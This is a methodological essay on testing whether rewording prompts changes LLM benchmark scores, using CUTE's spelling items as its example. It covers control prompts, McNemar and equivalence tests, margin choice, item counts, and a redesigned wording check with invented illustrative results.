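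Wordings can also agree because scores are near the maximum. The largest byte-level model that Wang and colleagues trained averaged 99.9% on CUTE's letter and word tasks, so no rewording could have raised its score noticeably. Agreement at the ceiling is more informative than agreement at the floor, because a confusing phrase could have lowered the score substantially. It shows that each phrase was good enough for these items, but not that the model was using the phrase, particularly since this model had already trained on similar exercises and may have recognised the task from its layout.

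### Control prompts for the spelling question

Each control below targets one of these mechanisms, using the "happy" item. The rest of the prompt stays the same except where noted in the table.

| Control | What the model receives | Result to look out for |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | happy: glad or apply? | The score doesn't change, so the instruction was adding nothing |
| Opposite criterion | Closer in meaning to "happy": glad or apply? | The model picks the same word as before, so it isn't using the criterion |
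| Irrelevant instruction | A remark about the weather, then the three words | The score is as good as with the real instruction, so something else gives the task away |
| Definition in place of the term | Which takes fewer single-letter changes to turn into "happy": glad or apply? | The score rises, so the term was probably an obstacle |
| No worked examples | The question alone | Wordings that used to agree now differ, so the examples were supplying the task |
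| Easier letters | h a p p y: g l a d or a p p l y? | The score rises, so the model had trouble getting at the letters |
| Unrelated wrong option | Closer in Levenshtein distance to "happy": desk or apply? | The score rises, so the related word was drawing the model away |
| Options in reverse order | The same question with "apply" first | The model picks the other word, so it was choosing by position |

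Removing the worked examples also removes the model's guide to the answer format, so a strict scorer will reject correct answers given in a different format. Following Min and colleagues, an evaluator could instead keep the examples and randomise their answers, so that half show the look-alike and half show the related word. The examples would still demonstrate the format but would no longer favour either task. A lower score wouldn't prove much, since contradictory examples may confuse a capable model, but a score that stayed high would be good evidence that the model was following the instruction.

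Another test is to use examples that contradict the instruction. If the instruction is to pick the word closer in spelling but all four examples show the word closer in meaning, the model's answer shows whether the instruction or the examples had more influence. This is useful to know before rewording either.

For the opposite criterion, "closer in meaning" is better than "less similar in spelling". Both reverse the right answer, but models often handle negative and excluding phrases badly, as they did in the tests of exact word counts, so a model might fail to reverse its answer only because of the phrasing. Even the better wording is useless on its own if the model guesses on the spelling question, because it will then pick the same word for both questions about half the time, and the evaluator will learn only that it is guessing.

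The definition is longer than the term and comes closer to describing a procedure. A higher score with the definition could mean that the model didn't know the term, or that it knew the term but benefited from the reminder. "Closer in spelling" avoids this problem because it contains no procedure, so both wordings are worth running.

When a model scores at the floor, perhaps the most useful control is to make the letters easier to pick out, so that a bad wording can lower the score. Edman and colleagues got a large effect from easier letters with the Amharic cipher in *EXECUTE*. If a model compares spaced-out words well under one wording, an evaluator can reword the question for those words and see whether the score changes. With ordinary words, the same test might show no difference because the score is already at the floor.

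### Phrases that ought to disagree

A wording check compares phrases that should give the same answers. It is much more convincing alongside a comparison of phrases that should give different answers. Suppose a model picks the same word on 95% of items when "closer in edit distance" replaces "closer in spelling". If it also picks the same word on 93% of items when "closer in meaning" replaces "closer in spelling", the 95% is little evidence that the model understands the task.

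This danger may be greater for models than for people. Sadrieh, reviewing earlier research, cites a 2025 finding by Aissi and colleagues that models without special training group prompts internally by shared words rather than by meaning. For example, "closer in spelling to 'happy'" and "closer in meaning to 'happy'" ask for different things but differ by only one word. "Looks more like 'happy'" asks for nearly the same thing as the spelling question but shares far fewer words with it. A model that grouped prompts by shared words would wrongly treat the spelling and meaning questions as equivalent.

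In a milder case from CUTE, "more semantically related" and "closer in meaning" gave similar scores, although opposites can be related without being close in meaning. Edman and colleagues note that antonyms turn up only occasionally in their data. If 30 of 1,000 items involved antonyms, a model that reversed its answer on every one would change its score by at most three percentage points. The overall agreement is therefore not a warning sign unless the model's answers also stay the same on the antonym items.

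CUTE's antonym items are poorly suited to that test because the other option is always a look-alike. An evaluator would need new items for which the phrases favor different answers, such as "coffee" with the options "mug" and "juice". SimLex-999 could help to find such words, because its human ratings of 999 word pairs separate similarity in meaning from association. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) uses this dataset.

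People would first have to answer the new items under both phrases, and the evaluator would keep the items on which their answers change. If people change their answers on 80% of the remaining items and a model does so on 5%, the model's matching scores under "semantically related" and "closer in meaning" would be a sign that it was missing a distinction in the instruction.

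## How should a wording check be run, and how similar is similar enough?

Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 spelling items with the wording "closer in Levenshtein distance" and again with "closer in spelling". The model gets 600 right the first time and 610 the second. Those scores look very similar, and CUTE reports only that the scores in its own check were very similar. To find out whether the wording mattered, the evaluator has to compare the results item by item.

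| | Right with "spelling" | Wrong with "spelling" |
|---|---|---|
| Right with "Levenshtein distance" | 550 | 50 |
| Wrong with "Levenshtein distance" | 60 | 340 |

With the new wording, the model correctly answered 60 items it had previously missed and missed 50 it had previously answered correctly. The score rose by only 1.0 point, but the result changed on 110 items, or 11% of the test.

Models with close scores often get different items right. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared compressed models, which save memory by storing their numbers less precisely, with the originals. Across 1,707 pairings of a model and a test, the median share of items that flipped between right and wrong was about five times the median difference in score. The two scores were identical in 145 pairings, but in 128 of those the two models got different items right.

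### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "the same"

McNemar's test is the standard test of a change in score when the same items appear twice. It ignores the 890 items that didn't flip. If the wording had no overall effect, each flip would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like a coin toss, so the question is how surprising a split of 60 to 50 would be:

(60 − 50)² ÷ (60 + 50) = 0.91

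Chance alone would produce a value at least this high about 34% of the time (p = 0.34), far above the usual 5% threshold. The difference isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the wording made no difference.

If the evaluator had used only 200 items and the same proportions had flipped, 12 one way and 10 the other, the p-value would be 0.67. If a high p-value counted as evidence that the wordings are the same, this smaller test would be better evidence than the larger one, and an evaluator who wanted two wordings to agree could test fewer items.

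Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) describe the same mistake in the life sciences in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*. In their example, a comparison of heart rates in two small groups gives a p-value of 0.28. A paper could easily report that heart rate did not differ, but there is too little data to rule out a difference of more than 3 beats per minute, the size they treat as important.

### Testing for equivalence

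An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator chooses an equivalence margin, the largest difference that still counts as "the same", and assumes that the true difference is at least that large. The usual procedure runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference above the margin and one to rule out an equally large difference in the other direction. If the tests rule out both, the evaluator can conclude that the wordings are equivalent within the margin.

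Checking whether a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin gives the same decision. The interval is 90% rather than the usual 95% because each of the two one-sided tests allows a 5% error.

For flips, the standard error of the difference is

√(gains + losses − (gains − losses)² ÷ items) ÷ items

With 60 gains and 50 losses on 1,000 items, the standard error is √109.9 ÷ 1,000, or about 1.05 percentage points. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the observed difference.

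| Items | Gained | Lost | Difference (points) | Standard error (points) | 90% interval (points) | Within 3 points? | Within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 | 50 | 1.0 | 1.05 | −0.7 to 2.7 | yes | no |
| 200 | 12 | 10 | 1.0 | 2.34 | −2.9 to 4.9 | no | no |

Both tests found a difference of 1.0, but only the larger one supports equivalence within 3 points. The smaller test's result doesn't show that the wordings differ, because 200 items are too few to tell either way.

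A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles in English and Korean, compared the two languages on 900 matched items per model. McNemar's test found a significant difference for four of the 12 models, but none of the four gaps exceeded 4.8 points, and all 12 models passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points. The 12 exclude models at the floor of the test, whose scores can match across versions because they can't solve either one.

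### Choosing the margin

*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), a widely used primer, bases the margin on the smallest effect worth caring about, which depends on the claim. If two models are 2 points apart on a leaderboard, a 3-point margin is too wide, because a wording effect inside it could reverse their order. The 10-point margin in *NOLLI* matches the tolerance of the benchmark's difficulty levels, which makes sense for a claim that a puzzle is about equally hard in both languages.

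*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) is a good example of how to justify a margin for similarity. Eight of the models it tested had similar scores, and a gap of 30 to 48 points separated them from another group. Its 5-point margin is several times smaller than that gap, so a difference within the margin would hardly affect which model anyone chose. The paper also repeats the analysis with margins of 3 and 7 points to show how much the conclusion depends on the choice.

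Borrowing a rule of thumb from another study is riskier. *GENIE* (2026), a measure of how novel a text is, uses an equivalence test to check that paraphrasing shifts scores by less than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the original scores. That margin may suit a continuous score. But if each item is marked right or wrong and the model gets half of them right, the standard deviation is 50 points, so the same rule would let two wordings differ by up to 10 points.

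Evaluators should choose the margin before they see any scores, because any interval fits inside a wide enough margin. In the worked example, any margin above 2.7 points would pass, so an evaluator who sees the result and then chooses 3 points has tested nothing. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) sensibly treats margins worked out afterwards only as statements that the data rule out effects of at least that size. An evaluator who forgot to choose a margin can still report that the data rule out a wording effect above 2.7 points, and let readers decide whether that is small.

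### How many items a margin requires

The number of items depends on the margin and on how often items flip. If the true difference is zero, an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of passing needs about

items = 8.56 × share of items that flip ÷ margin²

with both the share and the margin written as fractions. The 8.56 is (1.645 + 1.282)², where 1.645 comes from the 90% interval and 1.282 from the 80% chance of passing.

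| Share of items that flip (%) | Margin of 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4,280 | 1,070 | 480 | 170 |
| 11 | 9,420 | 2,360 | 1,050 | 380 |
| 20 | 17,130 | 4,280 | 1,900 | 690 |
| 50 | 42,820 | 10,700 | 4,760 | 1,710 |

Singh publishes similar tables for several benchmarks, but his formula uses 0.842 where it should use 1.282. The smaller value would be right if the estimate could fall outside the margin on only one side, but when the true difference is zero it can do so on either side. His item counts therefore give about a 60% chance of passing, not the 80% he states, and should be roughly 40% larger. If the true difference isn't zero, the evaluator needs even more items.

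Most of CUTE's models were close to the case in the table's bottom row. A model that guesses again for each wording of a two-option item changes its result on about half the items, so even 1,000 items can't reliably show that its scores on two wordings are within 5 points of each other.

### Item-by-item agreement

Cohen's κ can also measure how far two runs agree on individual items. In the worked example the wordings agree on 89% of items. Two unrelated sets of answers with scores of 60% and 61% would agree on 0.60 × 0.61 + 0.40 × 0.39, or 52%, so

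κ = (0.89 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.77

A model that guessed at random under each wording would get similar scores, but its κ would be near 0. A high κ isn't evidence of skill, because a model that always picks the first option has a κ of 1.

κ also behaves badly when scores are near the maximum. Suppose a model gets 970 of 1,000 items right under both wordings and 10 wrong under both, with 10 gained and 10 lost. The wordings agree on 98% of items, but κ is only 0.49. Publishing the four counts avoids the problem, since readers can calculate whatever they like from them.

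These statistics all require a record of which result belongs to which item. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept results for 5,000 problems but didn't link them across conditions, so it had to run its equivalence test on three averages per condition, although McNemar's test would have needed no extra model calls. Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original. None stated a margin in advance or came with item-by-item results for the relevant tasks.

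### Running the same prompt twice

The 110 flips in the worked example should be compared with the number of flips from a second run of the original prompt. If the second run flips 100 items, rewording has added almost nothing, but if it flips only 10, nearly all of the 110 come from the new phrase.

*Brittlebench* split the variance into one part for items and one for prompts. With several runs of each wording, an evaluator can divide the prompt part again:

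total variance = variance between items + variance between wordings of an item + variance between repeats of a wording

The table shows three items, each asked in four wordings with ten runs per wording.

| Item | Right answers out of 10, by wording | Variance from wording | Variance from repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 10, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 8, 8, 2, 2 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

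Across wordings, the model gets each item right half the time. Whether it answers correctly depends entirely on the wording for item 1 and not at all for item 2. With a single run per wording, the evaluator would probably see a mixture of right and wrong answers on both items and might blame the wording for both.

Ten runs per wording give only an estimate of the model's success rate. A model with a 50% chance of being right on every run, whatever the wording, will rarely get exactly 5 right under each wording, and the scatter looks like an effect of wording. The evaluator should subtract the variance this scatter adds from the variance between wordings. The added variance is the repeat variance divided by the number of runs, here 0.25 ÷ 10, or 0.025.

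If money is short, the evaluator can repeat only the original prompt. This gives a baseline number of flips, but it won't show whether some wordings make the model's answers less consistent than others.

### How many wordings, and who writes them

Two or three well-chosen wordings can test a suspicion about one phrase, but measuring how much scores vary across wordings takes many more. Three random phrasings have a 14% chance of including at least one of the worst 5% of reasonable phrasings, ten have a 40% chance and forty have an 87% chance. BenchDrift likewise needed about ten rewrites to find most of the fragile problems.

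Language models can write the phrasings, but people should check them. Mizrahi and colleagues generated paraphrases with GPT-3.5-Turbo, and a team member read every one. About 90% were valid for the elementary language tasks and 84% for a set of harder ones. A few bad paraphrases among 200 hardly affect an average, but one among three can decide the result, so an evaluator with a short list should read every phrasing alongside real test items.

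A model asked to rephrase the original instruction also tends to reuse its terms. One remedy is to show several people solved items without the instruction and ask them to write instructions for someone else. If none of them writes "Levenshtein distance", that suggests the term isn't how people would naturally describe the task.

The evaluator then has to run every wording on every model, because changing a single word can help one model and hurt another. Mizrahi and colleagues replaced "excludes" with "lacks" in instructions for writing a word without a given letter. The accuracy of Google's Flan-T5-large fell by an average of 28 points, while that of the larger Flan-T5-XL rose by 46.

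The list of wordings needs to be final before anyone sees a score. Suppose ten wordings score 41, 46, 50, 51, 52, 55, 58, 61, 64 and 70. An evaluator who tried all ten but reported only the three that scored 50, 51 and 52 could truthfully describe them as very similar. This can happen without dishonesty, because it is natural to drop a wording that "didn't work" and keep those that gave sensible results.

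### Mean, best or worst

Once there are several scores per model, the evaluator has to decide which to report. Here are two invented models with five wordings each.

| Model | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 (the benchmark's) | Wording 4 | Wording 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68 | 72 | 70 | 69 | 71 |
| B | 80 | 54 | 70 | 62 | 74 |

On the benchmark's own wording they tie. The other ways of reporting disagree about which is better.

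| What to report | A | B | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 70 | 68 | People who want to know how a model does with an ordinary phrasing |
| Worst | 68 | 54 | People for whom one badly phrased request could do harm |
| Best shared wording (wording 1) | 68 | 80 | People who must send every model the same words |
| Each model's own best | 72 | 80 | Companies that will write one instruction and keep it |

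The best shared wording is the one with the highest average score over the models. Here it suits model B but is model A's worst wording, so the comparison is unfair to A even though both models get the same prompt. Letting each model use its own best wording avoids this, but then the models are compared on different prompts.

With enough wordings, one will score well by luck, so for both kinds of best score Mizrahi and colleagues advise choosing the wording on one set of items and measuring the score on another. They also propose a combined score, which multiplies the best score by 1 minus the gap between best and mean. Model A gets 0.72 × 0.98 = 70.6% and model B gets 0.80 × 0.88 = 70.4%, practically a tie. I see no reason to prefer the combined score to printing the mean and the best side by side, since a single number hides how different these models are.

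### Estimating many wordings cheaply

Running 100 wordings on 1,000 items takes 100,000 answers. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimate the spread of scores from a small fraction of that. Their method, PromptEval, borrows from the statistics of school exams, where a pupil's chance of answering correctly depends on the pupil's ability minus the question's difficulty. In PromptEval, the wording takes the place of the pupil:

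chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(wording quality − item difficulty))

On an item with difficulty 0.5, a wording with quality 1.5 gives a 73% chance of a right answer, and a wording with quality 0.5 gives a 50% chance.

Suppose the evaluator can collect 2,000 answers, or 20 for each of 100 wordings. Averaging each wording's 20 answers gives a standard error of about 11 points, which is too large to be useful, partly because some wordings will have drawn easier items than others. PromptEval spreads the answers evenly over wordings and items, estimates the quality of each wording and the difficulty of each item together, and uses these estimates to predict the missing results. It then scores each wording by averaging its real and predicted results.

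Maia Polo and colleagues tested this on three benchmarks for which they had the full set of answers to compare with. Their estimate of the spread was accurate with as many answers as two to four ordinary runs of the benchmark would produce. They needed more answers to estimate the extremes of the range than the middle. They suggest reporting the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile as what a newcomer might get.

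On the exam benchmark MMLU, the choice among the 100 templates made little difference to a model's overall score, but within a single subject the best and worst templates typically scored around 10 points apart. The templates followed the approach of Sclar's group and varied features such as colons and dashes, so the result is more about layout than wording.

PromptEval can't replace a table of flips, because under its formula a good wording is better on every item. In Sadrieh's data, over half the variability on individual examples came from particular phrasings suiting particular examples. PromptEval's averages can still be accurate despite this simplification, but its predicted answers can't show which items flip. Maia Polo and colleagues also leave open how to choose the 100 wordings, and the estimate applies only to the wordings chosen, even if they are a poor selection.

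### Comparing the spread with the claim

Whether a spread of 6 points is large depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, had models play the participants in 12 published psychology and economics experiments, and scored how well the results supported the same conclusions as the human data. They compared four designs, which gave the model no description of the participant, an instruction to act as one, that instruction plus demographic details, or both plus a full backstory.

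Since the designs differ in their text, any rewrite might have changed the scores as much. To check, Liu and colleagues wrote two paraphrases of the demographic prompt and tested them with two models on two of the experiments.

| Model and experiment | Range across 3 wordings (points) | Range across 4 designs (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo, numerical anchoring | 2.4 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
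| Mistral Nemo, student drinking norms | 6.0 | 13.0 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, numerical anchoring | 1.3 | 8.1 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, student drinking norms | 13.3 | 24.4 | 1.8 |

This comparison is worth copying because it shows the wording effect beside the claimed effect, in the same units and from the same round of runs. Liu and colleagues note that the range across designs is larger than the claimed effect every time.

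The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because four random scores spread out more than three do, by about 22% on average if they follow a bell curve. A ratio of 1.3 is therefore close to what one would expect if the four designs were only paraphrases of each other. An evaluator can avoid this problem by using as many wordings as designs. A paraphrase effect of 13.3 points is also large enough to swamp a claimed 5-point advantage of one design over another on that experiment.

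### The same change, opposite effects

In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) asked three models to predict how 340 Americans had answered two survey questions about vaccines, given six facts about each person. They then rewrote the casual prompt as a formal survey record. On the question about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, they measured how far, on average, the predicted answers would have to move along the three-point scale to match the distribution of real answers.

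| Model | Change in distance from the real answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.074 (closer) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.088 (closer) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.038 (further away) |

An evaluator who tested the formal prompt only on GPT-5.4-mini would have recommended it, even though it made Claude's distribution worse. Averaging the three models' results would also have hidden this.

Finding a significant change in one model but not in another doesn't show that the models differ, so Huang and Lee tested the difference directly. Claude's change exceeded GPT-5.4-mini's by 0.112, with a 95% interval of 0.041 to 0.194. They also ran each prompt ten times and took the most common answer.

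The formal prompt changed several things at once, including the layout, which listed the personal facts as separate fields. In a follow-up, Huang and Lee tested each layout with each wording. For Claude on this question, the list moved the predictions closer to the real answers by 0.090, and the formal wording moved them away by 0.137. Comparing only the two full prompts would have shown just the net effect.

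Huang and Lee then wrote two more formal versions and set a criterion before running them. Each version's changes had to go in the same direction as the original's in at least four of six combinations of model and question, on each of two measures. Both versions passed. Setting the rule first was good practice, but the rule was lenient. If each direction were a coin toss, a version would match the original in four or more of the six combinations about 34% of the time on one measure. Huang and Lee acknowledge that the counts "do not establish that the wordings are equivalent".

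In a rerun one to two months later, the formal prompt's effect on GPT-5.4-mini's agreement with individual respondents had grown from 0.057 to 0.125 on a κ scale. Providers can update a model without changing its name, so an evaluator should run the wordings being compared on the same day, ideally in mixed order.

### CUTE's check, redesigned

Edman and colleagues wanted to know whether the term "Levenshtein distance" was keeping scores low. A redesigned check can answer that with about 2,000 items, twice as many as CUTE released, because a 5-point margin requires at least 1,710 items when models are guessing. The scripts that built the original triples are public, so an evaluator could generate more from a longer list of common words. A program should then remove any triple whose answer depends on the definition of distance and put the right answer first in half of the rest.

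Each model gets twelve prompts. The worked examples always use the same phrase as the question, and everything else is the same as in CUTE.

| Words shown as | Phrase | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | Closer in Levenshtein distance to "happy" | The original |
| | The same text again | Flips without any rewording |
| | Closer in edit distance to "happy" | The name "Levenshtein" |
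| | Closer in spelling to "happy" | Jargon in general; the main comparison |
| | Spelled more like "happy" | A second everyday phrase |
| | Takes fewer single-letter changes to turn into "happy" | A definition in place of the term |
| | Closer in meaning to "happy" | The opposite criterion |
| Spaced letters (h a p p y) | Closer in Levenshtein distance | The original, with room for the score to move |
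| | Closer in spelling | The main comparison, with room to move |
| | No instruction | Whether the examples alone give the task away |
| | Both phrases again, with half the examples showing the related word as the answer (two prompts) | Whether the phrase still works without the examples' help |

That makes 24,000 short answers per model. The models should include some that did well in 2024, such as Llama 3, to avoid the floor effect. Current models that reason before answering need a separate run with reasoning allowed.

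The main comparison is between "spelling" and "Levenshtein distance" on ordinary words, with a margin of 5 points and a stricter check at 3. Most models scored at least 76% on the meaning question and about 50% or less on the spelling question. A wording effect of 5 points would explain less than a fifth of that gap, so CUTE's conclusion would still hold.

If a model's whole 90% interval lies between −5 and 5, the evaluator reports that the term makes no difference of 5 or more. If the whole interval lies above 5, the term was an obstacle. Any other interval leaves the question open. For example, an interval from 2 to 8 shows an effect but doesn't settle whether it is larger than 5.

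An evaluator can claim that the term doesn't matter for any of thirteen models only if all thirteen pass, and that requirement is strict enough without a correction for multiple tests. Singling out one model as sensitive does require a correction, because thirteen independent tests at the 5% level have a 49% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

The evaluator publishes the prompts, margin and rules before running anything, and afterwards publishes a table like this one for each model. The results in this example are invented, and some rows are left out.

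| Prompt | Score (%) | Gained | Lost | Change and 90% interval (points) | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein distance | 52.0 | – | – | – | – |
| Levenshtein distance, second run | 51.8 | 30 | 34 | −0.2 (−0.9 to 0.5) | 0.94 |
| Edit distance | 52.6 | 130 | 118 | +0.6 (−0.7 to 1.9) | 0.75 |
| Spelling | 53.6 | 246 | 214 | +1.6 (−0.2 to 3.4) | 0.54 |
| Meaning | 86.0 | – | – | – | 0.01 |
| Spaced letters, Levenshtein distance | 88.0 | – | – | – | – |
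| Spaced letters, spelling | 90.5 | 90 | 40 | +2.5 (1.6 to 3.4) | 0.66 |
| Spaced letters, no instruction | 55.0 | 70 | 730 | −33.0 (−35.0 to −31.0) | 0.13 |

The ordinary-word rows use the first row as their baseline, and the spaced-letter rows use the first spaced-letter row. κ measures agreement on the word chosen.

This model passes if the allowed score difference between wordings is 5 points and fails if it is 3. Rewording flipped 23% of the items while a repeat run flipped 3%, so the phrase affected individual answers, though the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. With spaced letters, the model scores 88% with the technical term, and the everyday phrase adds a small but real 2.5 points. Without an instruction it drops to 55%, so the examples alone don't make the task clear. The low score on ordinary words therefore comes from trouble with the letters, not from the term.

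The evaluator should also release the result for every item under every prompt. A reader who thinks 5 points is too generous can then try a margin of 2 on the same data.
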